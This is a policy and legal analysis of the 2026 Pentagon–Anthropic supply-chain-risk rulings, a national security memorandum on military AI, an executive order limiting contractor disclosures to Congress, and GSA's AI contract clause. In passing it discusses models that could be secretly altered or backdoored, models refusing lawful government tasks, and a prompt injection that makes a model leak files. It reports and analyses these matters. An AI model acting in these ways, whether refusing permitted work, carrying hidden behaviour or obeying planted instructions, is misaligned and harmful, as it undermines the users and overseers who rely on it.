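The government's supporters also appeal to democratic accountability, but they would leave the decision to the executive. They argue that voters choose the president, the president's appointees run the military, and Congress and the courts set the legal limits, so a supplier that adds its own limits puts its judgment ahead of theirs on matters of war. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeals court. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer argues that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but cannot embed itself in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

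According to Fox News, a Pentagon spokesman said the department wanted neither mass surveillance of Americans nor weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the quarrel was less about these two uses than about who would decide the borderline cases. As an example of what worried him, Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told officials they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its red lines. A commander under missile attack has no time to make that call. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought a role in operations beyond its usage policies, but even an occasional need for permission could be intolerable in combat.

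The other half of the government's case is about security. Government lawyers said that Anthropic could secretly change how a model behaves before delivering it, so that the model followed the company's own moral and policy views. The developer controls the training that a model's behaviour depends on and supplies each new version. Nobody can yet take a large language model apart to see how it works, as an army can with a rifle, and testing might miss a change that appears only in rare conditions, which could be those of a real battle.

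This can be a problem even when the supplier is loyal. Anthropic openly trains Claude on a written set of principles, called a constitution, so that the model weighs helpfulness against avoiding harm. A model trained this way may decline a lawful order because it conflicts with those principles. If the Pentagon only stopped buying Claude itself, contractors could still use it in the products they sell to the military. An exclusion that covers subcontracts would also prevent that.

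I find no weakness in the government's claim that it may choose a supplier that accepts its terms, and Anthropic did not contest that claim. Amodei repeatedly offered to help move the Pentagon to another vendor.

 

It is harder to say whether the government could also label Anthropic a security risk and bar other contractors from using its product. The answer depends on the statutes and the evidence.

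### What the two statutes require

Congress passed what is now 10 U.S.C. 3252 in the defence act for 2011 because it feared that a globalised technology industry had exposed the Pentagon to attacks through its suppliers. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, at 41 U.S.C. 4713, gives agency heads a similar power but defines the risk more broadly.

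| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Secretary of Defense | The head of an agency |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct feared | Sabotage, malicious insertion of an unwanted function, or other ways to "subvert" a national security system | Sabotage, malicious insertion of an unwanted function, data extraction, or other ways to "manipulate" an information technology product |
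| Written findings | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same, plus the class of procurement actions that the agency may take |
| Safeguards | Consultation with procurement officials, and notice to Congress that discusses the less intrusive measures considered | Notice to the supplier and a chance to respond beforehand, unless an urgent national security interest justifies delay |
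| Where Anthropic sued | Federal district court in California | The D.C. Circuit, the only court that may review such an action |
| Result | Unlawful (27 August 2026) | Upheld, 2-1 (25 September 2026) |

Neither statute authorises the order Hegseth announced on 27 February, which forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. The government conceded in California that the order had no statutory basis, and did not defend it.

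### The California ruling

Judge Lin held that Anthropic did not fit the definition in section 3252. She read the statute as aimed at covert acts and hacking, whereas Anthropic had stated its position openly in a negotiation. She reasoned that a vendor does not become a potential adversary of the United States by asking awkward questions or refusing a contract term. If the Secretary could apply the label to any supplier he found too difficult to trust, the limits Congress wrote into the law would have no effect.

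The technical evidence also went against the government. Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Anthropic's witnesses explained that a deployed model is static and that the company cannot access, alter or shut it down. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test before approving. The government offered no evidence to the contrary and relied instead on the risk that a future version might be "poisoned". It also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

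Judge Lin found serious faults in the procedure. Hegseth had written that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered them, and he did not discuss them in his letters to Congress. Pentagon regulations call for the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract with Anthropic. The company had no chance to correct his account of its technology before the designation took effect, and the judge held that this violated its right to due process.

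Judge Lin's most serious finding was that the directives and the designation were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's speech, in violation of the First Amendment. Hegseth had accused the company of arrogance and "corporate virtue-signaling". In his memo, Michael attributed the rising risk partly to its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". That description was hard to reconcile with his friendly email two days later, on 4 March, and with the government's later talks with Anthropic about using its new model, Mythos, for sensitive work. Judge Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the Pentagon free to end its contracts with the company by lawful means.

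### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The appeals court reviewed a narrower action under a broader statute. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for himself and Judge Neomi Rao that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a security risk. He noted that Anthropic admits building restrictions into Claude to stop it from doing certain things, and that these had more than once stopped Claude from performing tasks for government users. He added that a recent dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in a military operation overseas had left the Pentagon unsure that it "would perform as needed and intended".

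Under the majority's reasoning, a supplier like Anthropic can be a risk under section 4713 if its design choices might deny the military a function it needs, even if it announces those choices and commits no sabotage. The wording gives this view some support, since "any person" can create the risk and "manipulate" is a looser word than "subvert". But "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions, and judges often read a general word in light of the specific ones before it. On that reading, the statute still concerns hostile interference rather than a disagreement about how a product should work.

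Katsas also rejected the constitutional claims. He held that the Pentagon had satisfied due process by promptly telling Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, then giving the company a fair chance to contest them. On the free speech claim, he held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because the company supported tighter AI regulation.

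The two courts drew different conclusions from some of the same events. Judge Lin discussed one episode of refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. On the overseas operation, she found that an unnamed Anthropic executive had made a comment to a software vendor, and that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to the use. Katsas considered the Pentagon's remaining uncertainty part of the risk, while Judge Lin wanted some concrete reason to believe that Anthropic would interfere and found none.

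The difference partly reflects how far each court would defer to the military. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* recounts that the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during a war. The United States was then fighting in Iran. The majority's caution is understandable, but courts have more reason to defer to the military's predictions about the battlefield than to its reading of a statute, because judges can interpret a statute at least as well as generals can.

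### The dissent and the request for rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the definition of a supply-chain risk. According to the summary in Clearinghouse, a database of court cases, she argued that Anthropic did fall within the definition. The summary almost certainly omits a "not", because the majority held that Anthropic did fall within it. If Anthropic falls outside the definition, the exclusion was unauthorised, and the court does not need to decide the constitutional claims.

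On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing en banc, by the full court instead of a three-judge panel. The argument for rehearing also centres on the definition. Frazier (2026) writes in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the panel relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, while the legislative history indicates that Congress had different threats in mind. He accepts that legislative history does not settle a case by itself, but it could matter here because the text supports more than one reading.

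Clearinghouse still listed the case as open in mid-November, with the panel's ruling in force. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably rehear it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, and appeals courts grant few requests for a full-court rehearing. Unless the full court intervenes, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it, despite Anthropic's victory in California.

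### What the ruling means for other defence suppliers

A firm that takes defence work can no longer assume that agreed limits will last. The Pentagon worked with Anthropic's restrictions for about two years and gave the company a top-secret clearance while they were in force. Then Hegseth changed the policy, and the same restrictions became part of the case for excluding Anthropic. A developer that negotiates limits today should expect a later Secretary to reopen them, perhaps when the military depends more on the product and the developer depends more on the revenue.

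The majority's reasoning could also apply to Anthropic's competitors, whose models also refuse some requests. OpenAI says it has more control over its deployed system than Anthropic had, since it can monitor use and update its classifiers. The Pentagon has accepted that arrangement for now, but the three facts Katsas relied on would not obviously protect OpenAI if the relationship deteriorated. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. CCIA, a technology trade association, supported Anthropic in court, but the opinion supports its claim on this point.

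Exclusion can also cost a firm far more than the contract in dispute. Anthropic's prototype agreement had a $200 million ceiling, but the company estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and more than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns. That estimate included the effect of Hegseth's unlawful ban on outside business, so the surviving exclusion should do less damage. Even so, *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, a Law360 article by lawyers at Blank Rome, advises contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. A cautious company may well stop, because checking which products contain Claude could cost more than switching to another model.

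The ruling does not compel a developer to sell to the military, and Hegseth did not carry out his threat to use the Defense Production Act. The ruling also does not allow the Pentagon to exclude a firm merely for supporting AI regulation. In practice, though, a company may struggle to separate its speech from its bargaining. Amodei's statement of 26 February both explained a refusal to sign and criticised government policy, and the two courts disagreed about which of these had provoked the response.

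In practice, a company that wants to stay in the defence market must accept every lawful use of its technology or risk exclusion. This gives it a strong duty to the buyer but no comparable duty to the public.

Congress could protect the military's legitimate interest by less damaging means if it amended both statutes so that an openly stated contract limit alone does not count as a supply-chain risk. In exchange, a supplier would have to tell the Pentagon which kinds of task its model is trained to refuse, give notice before a new version changes them, and keep the system running for a fixed handover period if the contract ends. Commanders would know in advance what a model would not do, and the Pentagon could still decline to buy from a supplier whose limits it disliked. Officials could still exclude suppliers that conceal a restriction or tamper with a system as supply-chain risks. Congress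 would also have to decide which kinds of AI surveillance the law should forbid, because protecting a supplier's right to object would not prevent surveillance that every supplier is willing to support.

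## Two presidential orders of 2026 that bind contractors

President Trump signed two documents in 2026 that set conditions for companies doing business with the government. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, signed on 5 June, covers AI used by the military and intelligence agencies and is meant to prevent suppliers from switching it off. An executive order signed on 20 November covers federal contractors in every industry and controls what they may tell Congress. Congress did not vote on either document. A firm that violates either one can lose its contracts.

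### The four pillars of Memorandum 11

Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) three months after the Pentagon excluded Anthropic. It covers the "national security enterprise", meaning the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and any other agency with a national security role. The memorandum groups the administration's policy under four "pillars": adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability.

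Under the adoption pillar, agencies should remove unnecessary barriers to AI and work closely with industry to get the most advanced models to their staff "without delay". Under the adaptation pillar, they should take commercial or open-source AI from a range of suppliers and fit it to the job. They may customise a product or build their own where security or the mission rules out a commercial one.

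The assurance pillar, which covers testing and control, requires agencies to make sure that their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. People can shape a steerable system's internal behaviour towards given objectives, and they can monitor and correct a controllable one. Neither definition specifies whether the developer or the government should have this ability, but the rest of the pillar leaves little doubt that it is the government, because it directs agencies to take certain powers away from the developer.

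The accountability pillar bars agencies from developing or using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". Commanders and agency heads are responsible for compliance. Like the phrase "any lawful use", the surveillance ban rules out nothing that the law permits.

The president addressed these conditions to officials, so they bind a company only when an agency writes them into a contract. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects agencies to do so, and its *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) advises AI suppliers to watch how the pillars turn into contract requirements.

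### The rule against disabling a fielded system

Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary has the capability to "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that American forces depend on, unless the government knows and approves. The rule covers a supplier's capabilities regardless of its intent, so a company that had never interrupted a military customer would still fall short if it kept a remote off switch that the government had not approved.

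The requirement's effect depends on where the model runs. If the military holds a copy on its own servers and the developer cannot reach it, the developer has no control over that copy to give up. Anthropic's witnesses described much the same arrangement to Judge Lin, so Anthropic may already have met most of the requirement when the Pentagon excluded the company. OpenAI's cloud arrangement is harder to reconcile with the requirement, because a classifier that blocks an analyst's request prevents a use of the model. OpenAI can reply that the government approved the arrangement by signing the contract, but the government can presumably withdraw that approval.

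The sentence is also badly drafted. The words about federal knowledge and approval directly follow "materially modify", so a strict reader could apply them only to modifications. Under that reading, a company could not keep any ability to prevent use, even with federal approval. That would be hard to reconcile with buying cloud services, because nearly every cloud provider can interrupt its own service.

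The administration wants the rule so that forces have "full confidence that those tools will be available when they matter most" and nobody can cut the supply chain during a conflict. A Fudan University summary of the memorandum cites an analysis by the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, that ties the clause directly to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The case for the rule doesn't depend on that dispute, though, because a supplier might also go bankrupt, suffer a cyberattack or ship a routine update that makes the model worse at the one task a unit relies on. A commander who has planned an operation around a system has a strong claim to be told before it changes.

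The same rule could delay security fixes. Suppose a developer discovers that a hidden instruction in a document can make its model leak the files it is reading. The developer could fix the model for its commercial customers that night, but if the fix counts as a material modification, the military version would have to wait for approval. A contract could let the developer make urgent security fixes as long as it notifies the agency, and give the agency, say, 48 hours to decide on other changes.

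The memorandum does not require anyone to report such a flaw. It defines "AI incident response", which covers malfunctions and attacks, but the public text never uses the term again. The drafters may have cut a provision on incidents or moved it to the classified annex.

The no-disable rule also overrides any developer's promise to withdraw a dangerous model, since only the government could decide to take a military system out of service. The rule applies to any system that personnel "depend on for their missions". This is defensible for a weapon in the middle of a battle, but much harder to defend for an office assistant on a Pentagon network, where a day's interruption would do little harm.

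### Terminations and waivers

The memorandum directs the Secretary of Defense, the Director of National Intelligence and the heads of other agencies with national security systems to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the four pillars. The instruction also covers work that a company does as a subcontractor.

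Officials can terminate a contract "for default or for convenience". Under ordinary procurement rules, a default termination treats the firm as having broken its contract and can make it pay the extra cost of a replacement. A termination for convenience requires no breach, so an agency could end a contract over conduct the contract allowed, such as bargaining repeatedly for limits on use.

Memorandum 11 does not define "pattern of conduct" and gives the company no notice or hearing. An agency that relies on it can also avoid the written findings that the supply-chain statutes require, as long as it ends only its own contracts and subcontracts. A company that lost its contracts for criticising the policy could still sue for retaliation under the Constitution, but the two courts' opposite rulings on Anthropic's speech claim make the result hard to predict.

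Agency heads may grant waivers of up to a year where they need the relationship for national security. The permitted grounds include operational needs, testing and sharing threat intelligence. The agency head must personally report each waiver in writing within 30 days to the president's science and national security advisers. The memorandum does not specify whether an agency can renew a waiver, and it does not require anyone to tell Congress about one.

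The government's later talks with Anthropic about Mythos make it easy to see why officials wanted this exception. A waiver lets an agency use a company's best model while still treating the company as unacceptable in general. It also gives the agency leverage, because the company knows when its permission runs out.

### From the 2024 memorandum to the follow-up policies

Memorandum 11 replaced National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden signed in October 2024, and rescinded the guidance associated with it. Biden also wanted agencies to adopt AI faster, but he tied adoption to risk management. A companion framework listed forbidden uses and made agencies assess the risks of "high-impact" ones. The 2024 memorandum also made the AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, the main government contact for developers willing to have their models tested. (Trump dealt with voluntary review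 of new models in a separate order in June 2026, which a later section covers.)

Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift from governance first to speed first. Modern Diplomacy's *What Happens When the US Military Puts AI in Charge* (2026) reports the White House's statement that the old memorandum had "burdened American AI adoption", but calls the fairness of that description debatable. The repeal removed few obligations for suppliers, because Biden's rules mostly governed how agencies behaved. Trump's memorandum puts more pressure on the companies.

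The memorandum also directs agencies to form partnerships with willing companies to protect advanced models from theft, including "distillation", in which a rival trains its own model on another model's outputs. The help may include threat intelligence, joint security research, assistance with vetting staff and better protection for data centres. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) presents this protection against foreign theft and manipulation as one of the memorandum's two main aims. The argument from reciprocity would support asking for a public benefit in return, such as a published summary of a model's known failures, but the memorandum attaches no such condition.

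Much of the detail depends on later documents. Counted from 5 June, the 90-day deadlines fell on 3 September and the 120-day deadlines on 3 October.

| What officials had to produce | Who was responsible | Due in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Update of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons | Secretary of Defense | 3 September |
| Governance policy for AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget office | 3 September |
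| Classified annex on sensitive issues | Not specified | 3 September |
| Purchasing procedures that bring in new models quickly from several vendors | Pentagon and intelligence agencies | 3 October |
| Joint strategy on AI risk, with baseline security practices | Director of National Intelligence, Pentagon and National Security Agency | 3 October |
| Standard methods for testing and verifying AI | Pentagon, through the National Security Agency, and Director of National Intelligence | 3 October |

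The governance policy probably matters most to the public. The memorandum directs the policy's drafters to follow, as closely as is appropriate, the budget office's rules for civilian agencies, which include testing and impact assessments for high-impact AI. The policy could therefore restore some of the caution in Biden's framework. The annex is deliberately secret. The testing methods could help outsiders, but White House advisers review them first, and officials have to publish them only "where appropriate".

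Civil-liberties groups doubt that any of this will protect people's rights. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) objects that the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. The text partly supports that charge. The accountability pillar adds almost nothing to what the law already forbids, and the closing provisions state that the memorandum creates no right enforceable against the government. Someone an agency had wrongly put under surveillance could sue under the Fourth Amendment or a privacy statute, but not under Memorandum 11.

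The administration has good reason to hold commanders responsible for how a system is used, since they make that decision. But this accountability works mainly inside the government, where the superior who judges the commander may have wanted the same result. In principle, an agency could also use its termination power to protect the public, by ending a contract with a supplier that had repeatedly helped with unlawful surveillance. This is unlikely to happen often, since the agency would be punishing the supplier for work that a government customer had requested.

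The memorandum's firm duties are owed to the buyer. A supplier must keep its system available and get approval for changes, but it can do both without the public learning how well the system works.

### What contractors must report and withhold

Executive Order 14438 of 20 November makes it harder for members of Congress to ask how a military model performs when the public cannot see for itself. Trump signed the order less than three weeks after Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections. Government contracts are among the Democrats' main targets for investigation, according to *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. The order covers AI suppliers along with other contractors but does not single them out.

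A contractor must immediately notify both the White House and its contracting agency of any "pending or future congressional request" about its communications or work with the executive branch, and must coordinate its reply with them. If either decides that executive privilege protects a communication, the contractor must follow instructions to withhold it. Executive privilege is the president's power to keep certain deliberations from Congress, the courts and the public. ABC News' *Trump orders federal contractors to coordinate with White House on congressional inquiries* (2026) quotes the notification requirement and cites a Bloomberg Government estimate that roughly 100,000 companies hold federal contracts.

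A contractor must report a request about any of its government "work", but it is instructed to withhold only communications that officials consider privileged. A company asked about its prices or safety tests must therefore report the question even if nobody could plausibly claim privilege over the answer.

Subcontractors on federal contracts have the same duties, and agencies must make the main contractor answerable for their compliance, as Crowell & Moring's *OMB Issues New Policy on Federal IT Transparency and Acquisition Oversight* (2026) notes in a short summary of the order. A frontier developer whose model is inside another company's product will probably find these duties in its contract with that company. A developer whose only federal deal is an other transaction agreement might argue that it is not a "federal contractor", because the law does not treat those agreements as contracts.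 That argument would be risky to test, and it would fail for any developer that also sells to an agency under an ordinary contract.

The penalties are termination or cancellation of the contract, suspension, and debarment, which shuts a company out of future federal work. Higham (2026) notes in *Trump tightens grip on information shared with Congress* that agencies must consider these penalties but do not have to impose them. The White House budget office will write guidance on compliance.

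The government is less restrictive about information that flows to the executive branch. In March, the same budget office told agencies to write clauses requiring technology vendors to disclose prices and usage, with no limit on sharing the data between agencies. If a committee asks for the same data, however, the vendor must warn the White House.

### If a committee asks for test results

Suppose that in February 2027 the House Armed Services Committee writes to a frontier developer about a military version of its model that intelligence analysts use. The committee asks how often the model invented facts or ignored its operators' instructions in testing. The developer must tell the White House and the Pentagon about the letter immediately. If it supplies the model through another contractor, that contractor is accountable if the developer fails to do so.

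The developer's lawyers would then have to sort the records. Some tests took place before delivery, and the developer never sent the results to the government. Those results are not communications with the executive branch, so the duty to withhold should not apply to them. But the White House would still know about the request before the developer replied, and a company that wants its contract renewed may withhold the results anyway if it senses that the White House would prefer that.

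The developer also sent the Pentagon a test report, which is a communication. Officials could claim privilege over it, but the claim would be weak for a table of error rates, because courts generally protect agencies' internal deliberations more than plain facts. The claim would be stronger for emails in which officials debated whether the error rate was acceptable, especially if the discussion had reached the president's own advisers. Cleared staff would still have to handle any classified results securely, as they did before the order.

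Privilege could extend further if courts accept an August 2026 opinion in which the Justice Department argued that privilege covers the president's contacts with "private advisers" related to official presidential decisions. The opinion defines these advisers as "anyone the President consults outside the Executive Branch", according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *DOJ’s Office of Legal Counsel Memo on Executive Privilege*. If the developer's chief executive had discussed the test results with Trump before the president decided whether to deploy the model, the administration could claim privilege over that conversation too. Semafor's *Tech companies mum on Trump executive privilege memo* (2026) reported that OpenAI, SpaceX, Nvidia, Meta and Apple did not respond to questions about the opinion. Alyssa DaCunha, a lawyer who handles congressional investigations, told Semafor that the opinion could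 cover many business leaders who would be surprised to learn they were presidential advisers.

If the Pentagon tells the developer to withhold the report, the developer can legally decline a committee's letter asking for it, because the letter is only a request. Much oversight begins with such letters, and companies have often cooperated to stay on good terms with both sides, so the order may well have its greatest effect on these requests. Some developers may even welcome the order, because a company with embarrassing results could truthfully tell the committee that it had instructions to withhold them.

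If the committee issues a subpoena, the developer risks debarment by complying. If it obeys the Pentagon instead, the House can vote to hold it in contempt of Congress, which is a crime. Tillipman (2026), in *Trump’s new contractor executive order is an affront to Congress’ oversight authority*, describes the choice as between "an existential risk to their business today and contempt proceedings tomorrow". Ahdout (2026), in *Congressional Oversight, Federal Contractors, and the Specter of an Executive Order*, also warns that the order may force contractors to risk contempt.

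The timing in Tillipman's phrase matters. The Justice Department decides whether to prosecute contempt, and it is unlikely to charge a company for obeying the sitting president. But prosecutors generally have five years to bring a federal charge, and a new president takes office in January 2029. A company deciding in 2027 would probably fear losing its contracts more, because that could happen within weeks.

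The committee has other ways to get the results, but each has an obstacle. It can question Pentagon officials, but the White House counsel, Will Scharf, has told agencies to get approval before their employees testify. It can ask GAO, which has a legal right to see the records of larger "other transaction" agreements, but Trump has nominated Eric Ueland, a senior official in his own budget office, to run GAO for the next 15 years. An engineer at the developer could also go to Congress independently. Federal law protects employees of defence contractors who report a serious danger to public safety to a member of Congress. An executive order cannot repeal that protection, but the law makes an exception for intelligence work.

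The Pentagon's inspector general does not depend on Congress for information. The office opened an audit of awards to defence technology start-ups, including AI firms, on the day Trump signed the order, according to YAC News' *Trump threatens contractors with blacklisting over congressional disclosures* (2026). Auditors will examine whether the awards complied with laws against improper influence. The audit is a useful check on how the money was spent, but it would not show the committee how well a model works.

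### The dispute over executive privilege

The administration says officials must be able to speak candidly with contractors. In a fact sheet quoted by ABC News, the White House warned that if agencies could not count on confidentiality, they would share less and "deadlock critical government programs". This concern is fair, because the privilege belongs to the president, and a contractor may not know that a document in its files records a confidential discussion. If the contractor hands that document to a committee, the president cannot undo the disclosure. Memorandum 11 also asks agencies to share threat intelligence with AI companies, and they will share it more readily if they trust the companies to keep it confidential.

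Trump's lawyers also argue that separate legal strategies and lawsuits over the same request waste taxpayers' money, according to Inquisitr's *Trump orders contractors to notify White House before responding to Congress* (2026). This argument looks secondary, but the order's legal basis may depend on it, because the White House's *Protecting the Executive’s Privileges and Enhancing Efficiencies in Federal Contracting* (2026) invokes the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act, which lets a president set purchasing policies that promote economy and efficiency. Several appeals courts refused to let President Biden use that Act to require contractors' staff to be vaccinated. A judge might similarly doubt that Congress meant a law about efficient purchasing to control what companies tell Congress.

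The order also asserts that Congress may seek information only for a valid legislative purpose "that does not intrude on core Executive functions". The need for a legislative purpose is settled law, but the bar on intrusion is more contentious. Under the order, the White House and the agencies first decide whether a request intrudes, and they can punish, before any court has ruled, a contractor that disagrees. Congress has a legislative purpose in asking how military AI performs, because it funds the models and may have to decide which uses of them to forbid.

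Presidents of both parties have resisted congressional inquiries by claiming privilege. In his first term, Trump also tried to keep private companies' information from Congress. Co-Equal, a group that supports congressional oversight, records that his administration used nondisclosure agreements to stop companies from informing Congress, and that lawsuits sought to prevent third parties from complying with subpoenas. The November order goes further by making cooperation with the White House a general condition of doing business with the federal government.

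Representative Robert Garcia of California, the Democrat expected to lead the House Oversight Committee from January, had already said of the Justice Department's August opinion that "we are ready to fight to uphold our power and authority". After the midterms he advised the administration to "Lawyer up", and Scharf suggested that some Democratic investigations might themselves be criminal. A court will probably have to settle whether a contractor can be punished for obeying a subpoena. Privilege cases can take years, so an AI model may be obsolete by the time a committee receives its test results.

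Under this order, contractors owe the duty to the government as buyer, and specifically to the White House. Even if a Pentagon official were happy for Congress to see a test report, the president's staff could order the contractor to withhold it. People outside the contract gain nothing directly, and they lose some of the scrutiny that their representatives would have carried out. That loss is especially serious when the contractor supplies AI, because officials have already redacted much of AI suppliers' agreements with the Pentagon, and few people outside the executive branch have both the power to demand the redacted text and the clearance to read it.

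A narrower rule would meet the administration's legitimate concern. A contractor could notify the White House of a request, and the president would have ten working days to claim privilege in writing over particular documents. The contractor would then hand over everything else, and no agency could penalise it for obeying a subpoena. Congress could also reduce disputes through the annual defence authorisation act. The act could require any developer supplying a frontier model for national security work to send its test results to the armed services and intelligence committees when it sends them to the agency. Trump could veto the bill to keep those results from Congress, but that would delay the military's main legislation.

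## The AI clause in US civilian government contracts

Civilian agencies buy much of their AI through contracts that the General Services Administration (GSA) sets up for the whole government, so a single clause in those contracts can bind a large part of the industry. In 2026 GSA wrote such a clause for AI, numbered 552.239-7001 in its supplement to the FAR. It published a sweeping draft in March and a narrower one in June, and its staff have had to include the final version in new contracts since 19 October. Anyone could read and object to both drafts, which was not possible with the Pentagon's agreements.

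### What the "woke AI" order makes vendors document

Part of the clause carries out Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which President Trump signed in July 2025. The order directs agencies to buy only large language models (LLMs) that follow two "unbiased AI principles". A model must be truthful, which includes acknowledging uncertainty when the evidence is incomplete. It must also be politically neutral, which means developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

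Neutrality is hard to certify, because people who disagree about abortion or immigration also disagree about what a neutral answer would be. The order partly avoids this problem by letting a vendor disclose its judgments. The vendor can show the agency its test results, specifications or system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. Agencies should avoid demanding the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned.

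In December 2025 the White House budget office set out specific requirements in memo M-26-04. An agency buying any language model must get four things from the vendor: an acceptable use policy, a card summarising how the developer built and tested the model, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. For more detail, the agency can ask how the developer trained the model, what the system prompt contains, how the model scored on bias tests and what a reseller has changed.

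The memo requires the vendor to give this information to the agency but not to publish it. The four basic items add little to what is already public, since the leading developers post their use policies and model cards online. Outsiders would learn more from the details of training, system prompts and bias tests, but vendors have to provide those only to an agency that asks.

### From the March draft to the final text

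The clause began as a text that the General Services Administration (GSA) circulated in January, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). GSA planned to add the March draft to the next update of its schedule contracts, a catalogue of pre-negotiated deals. The law firm Wiley reports in *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026) that GSA dropped that plan after companies asked for more time. GSA published the June redraft in the Federal Register, with comments due by 3 August.

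| | March draft | June redraft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the model comes from | American systems only | Maximise use of models from US-incorporated companies | Limits on foreign control, with exceptions for some open models |
| What the 72-hour notice covers | Confirmed or suspected security incidents | Security incidents | Material violations of the clause |
| Records of how officials use the system | Protected, but with a key term undefined | The same | Protected, with the term defined |
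| Political neutrality | Both principles written into the clause | Principles kept | Reasonable efforts to be accurate and objective |
| Conflict with the vendor's own terms | The clause prevails | The clause prevails | The clause prevails |

The March draft of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) made its boldest demand about permitted uses. It would have required contractors to grant an irrevocable licence "for any lawful Government purpose", much as Hegseth had demanded for the Pentagon. It also said that the system "must not refuse" a request because of the vendor's discretionary policies. GSA added that vendors would not have to retrain a model or alter its weights to comply. Vendors could therefore keep a refusal that the model had learned in training, but would presumably have to remove a separate filter that blocked the same request. This distinction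 is odd because it depends on how the developer built a safeguard and ignores what the safeguard prevents.

GSA had narrowed this licence by June, and the Professional Services Council, which represents federal contractors, welcomed the change (PSC, 2026). GSA has probably dropped the ban on refusals too. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, describes the final text in some detail and reports no such ban. A ban would have been major news seven months after the fight with Anthropic.

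The change affects how useful the clause's precedence over vendor terms is to the government. Every draft kept that precedence, which JD Supra's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* describes as a break with GSA's usual deference to commercial software terms. But it applies only where two terms conflict. If a developer's policy forbade using its model to identify protesters, the March draft's licence for any lawful purpose would have conflicted with that policy and overridden it. If the government has no contractual right to every lawful use, there may be no conflict, and the policy can stand.

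The American-only rule was the least workable of the early demands. It covered "any AI components" that a non-US entity had made, developed or controlled. Read literally, it could have excluded a US model that relied on a software library written in Canada. In June, GSA instead asked contractors to maximise their use of models from companies incorporated in the United States and subject to its law, as Wiley explained in *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause*. This moved the test from the origin of the parts to legal control over the company, which is closer to the security concern. Some limits on foreign control remain in the final text.

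The March draft would have required contractors to report suspected as well as confirmed breaches within 72 hours, send daily updates until they had resolved the incident, and keep the relevant logs for at least 90 days. PubKGroup, a procurement news service, still listed the 72-hour incident notice in its digest of the June draft. The final clause gives contractors 72 hours to tell the contracting officer about a material violation of the clause itself, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Breaches and violations can overlap, but a hacker could break into a system whose operator had followed every rule, and a vendor could violate the clause without any break-in, for example by training a new model on an agency's prompts. Agencies need to hear about both. FedRAMP, the government's security programme for cloud products, has its own incident-reporting procedures.

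### Who owns the traces of government work

All the drafts protected what officials type into a model and what it returns. Under the March text, the government would own both, and the vendor could use them only for performing the contract, providing support or other purposes the contracting officer had approved in writing. The vendor could not train models on them or use them in its own business planning.

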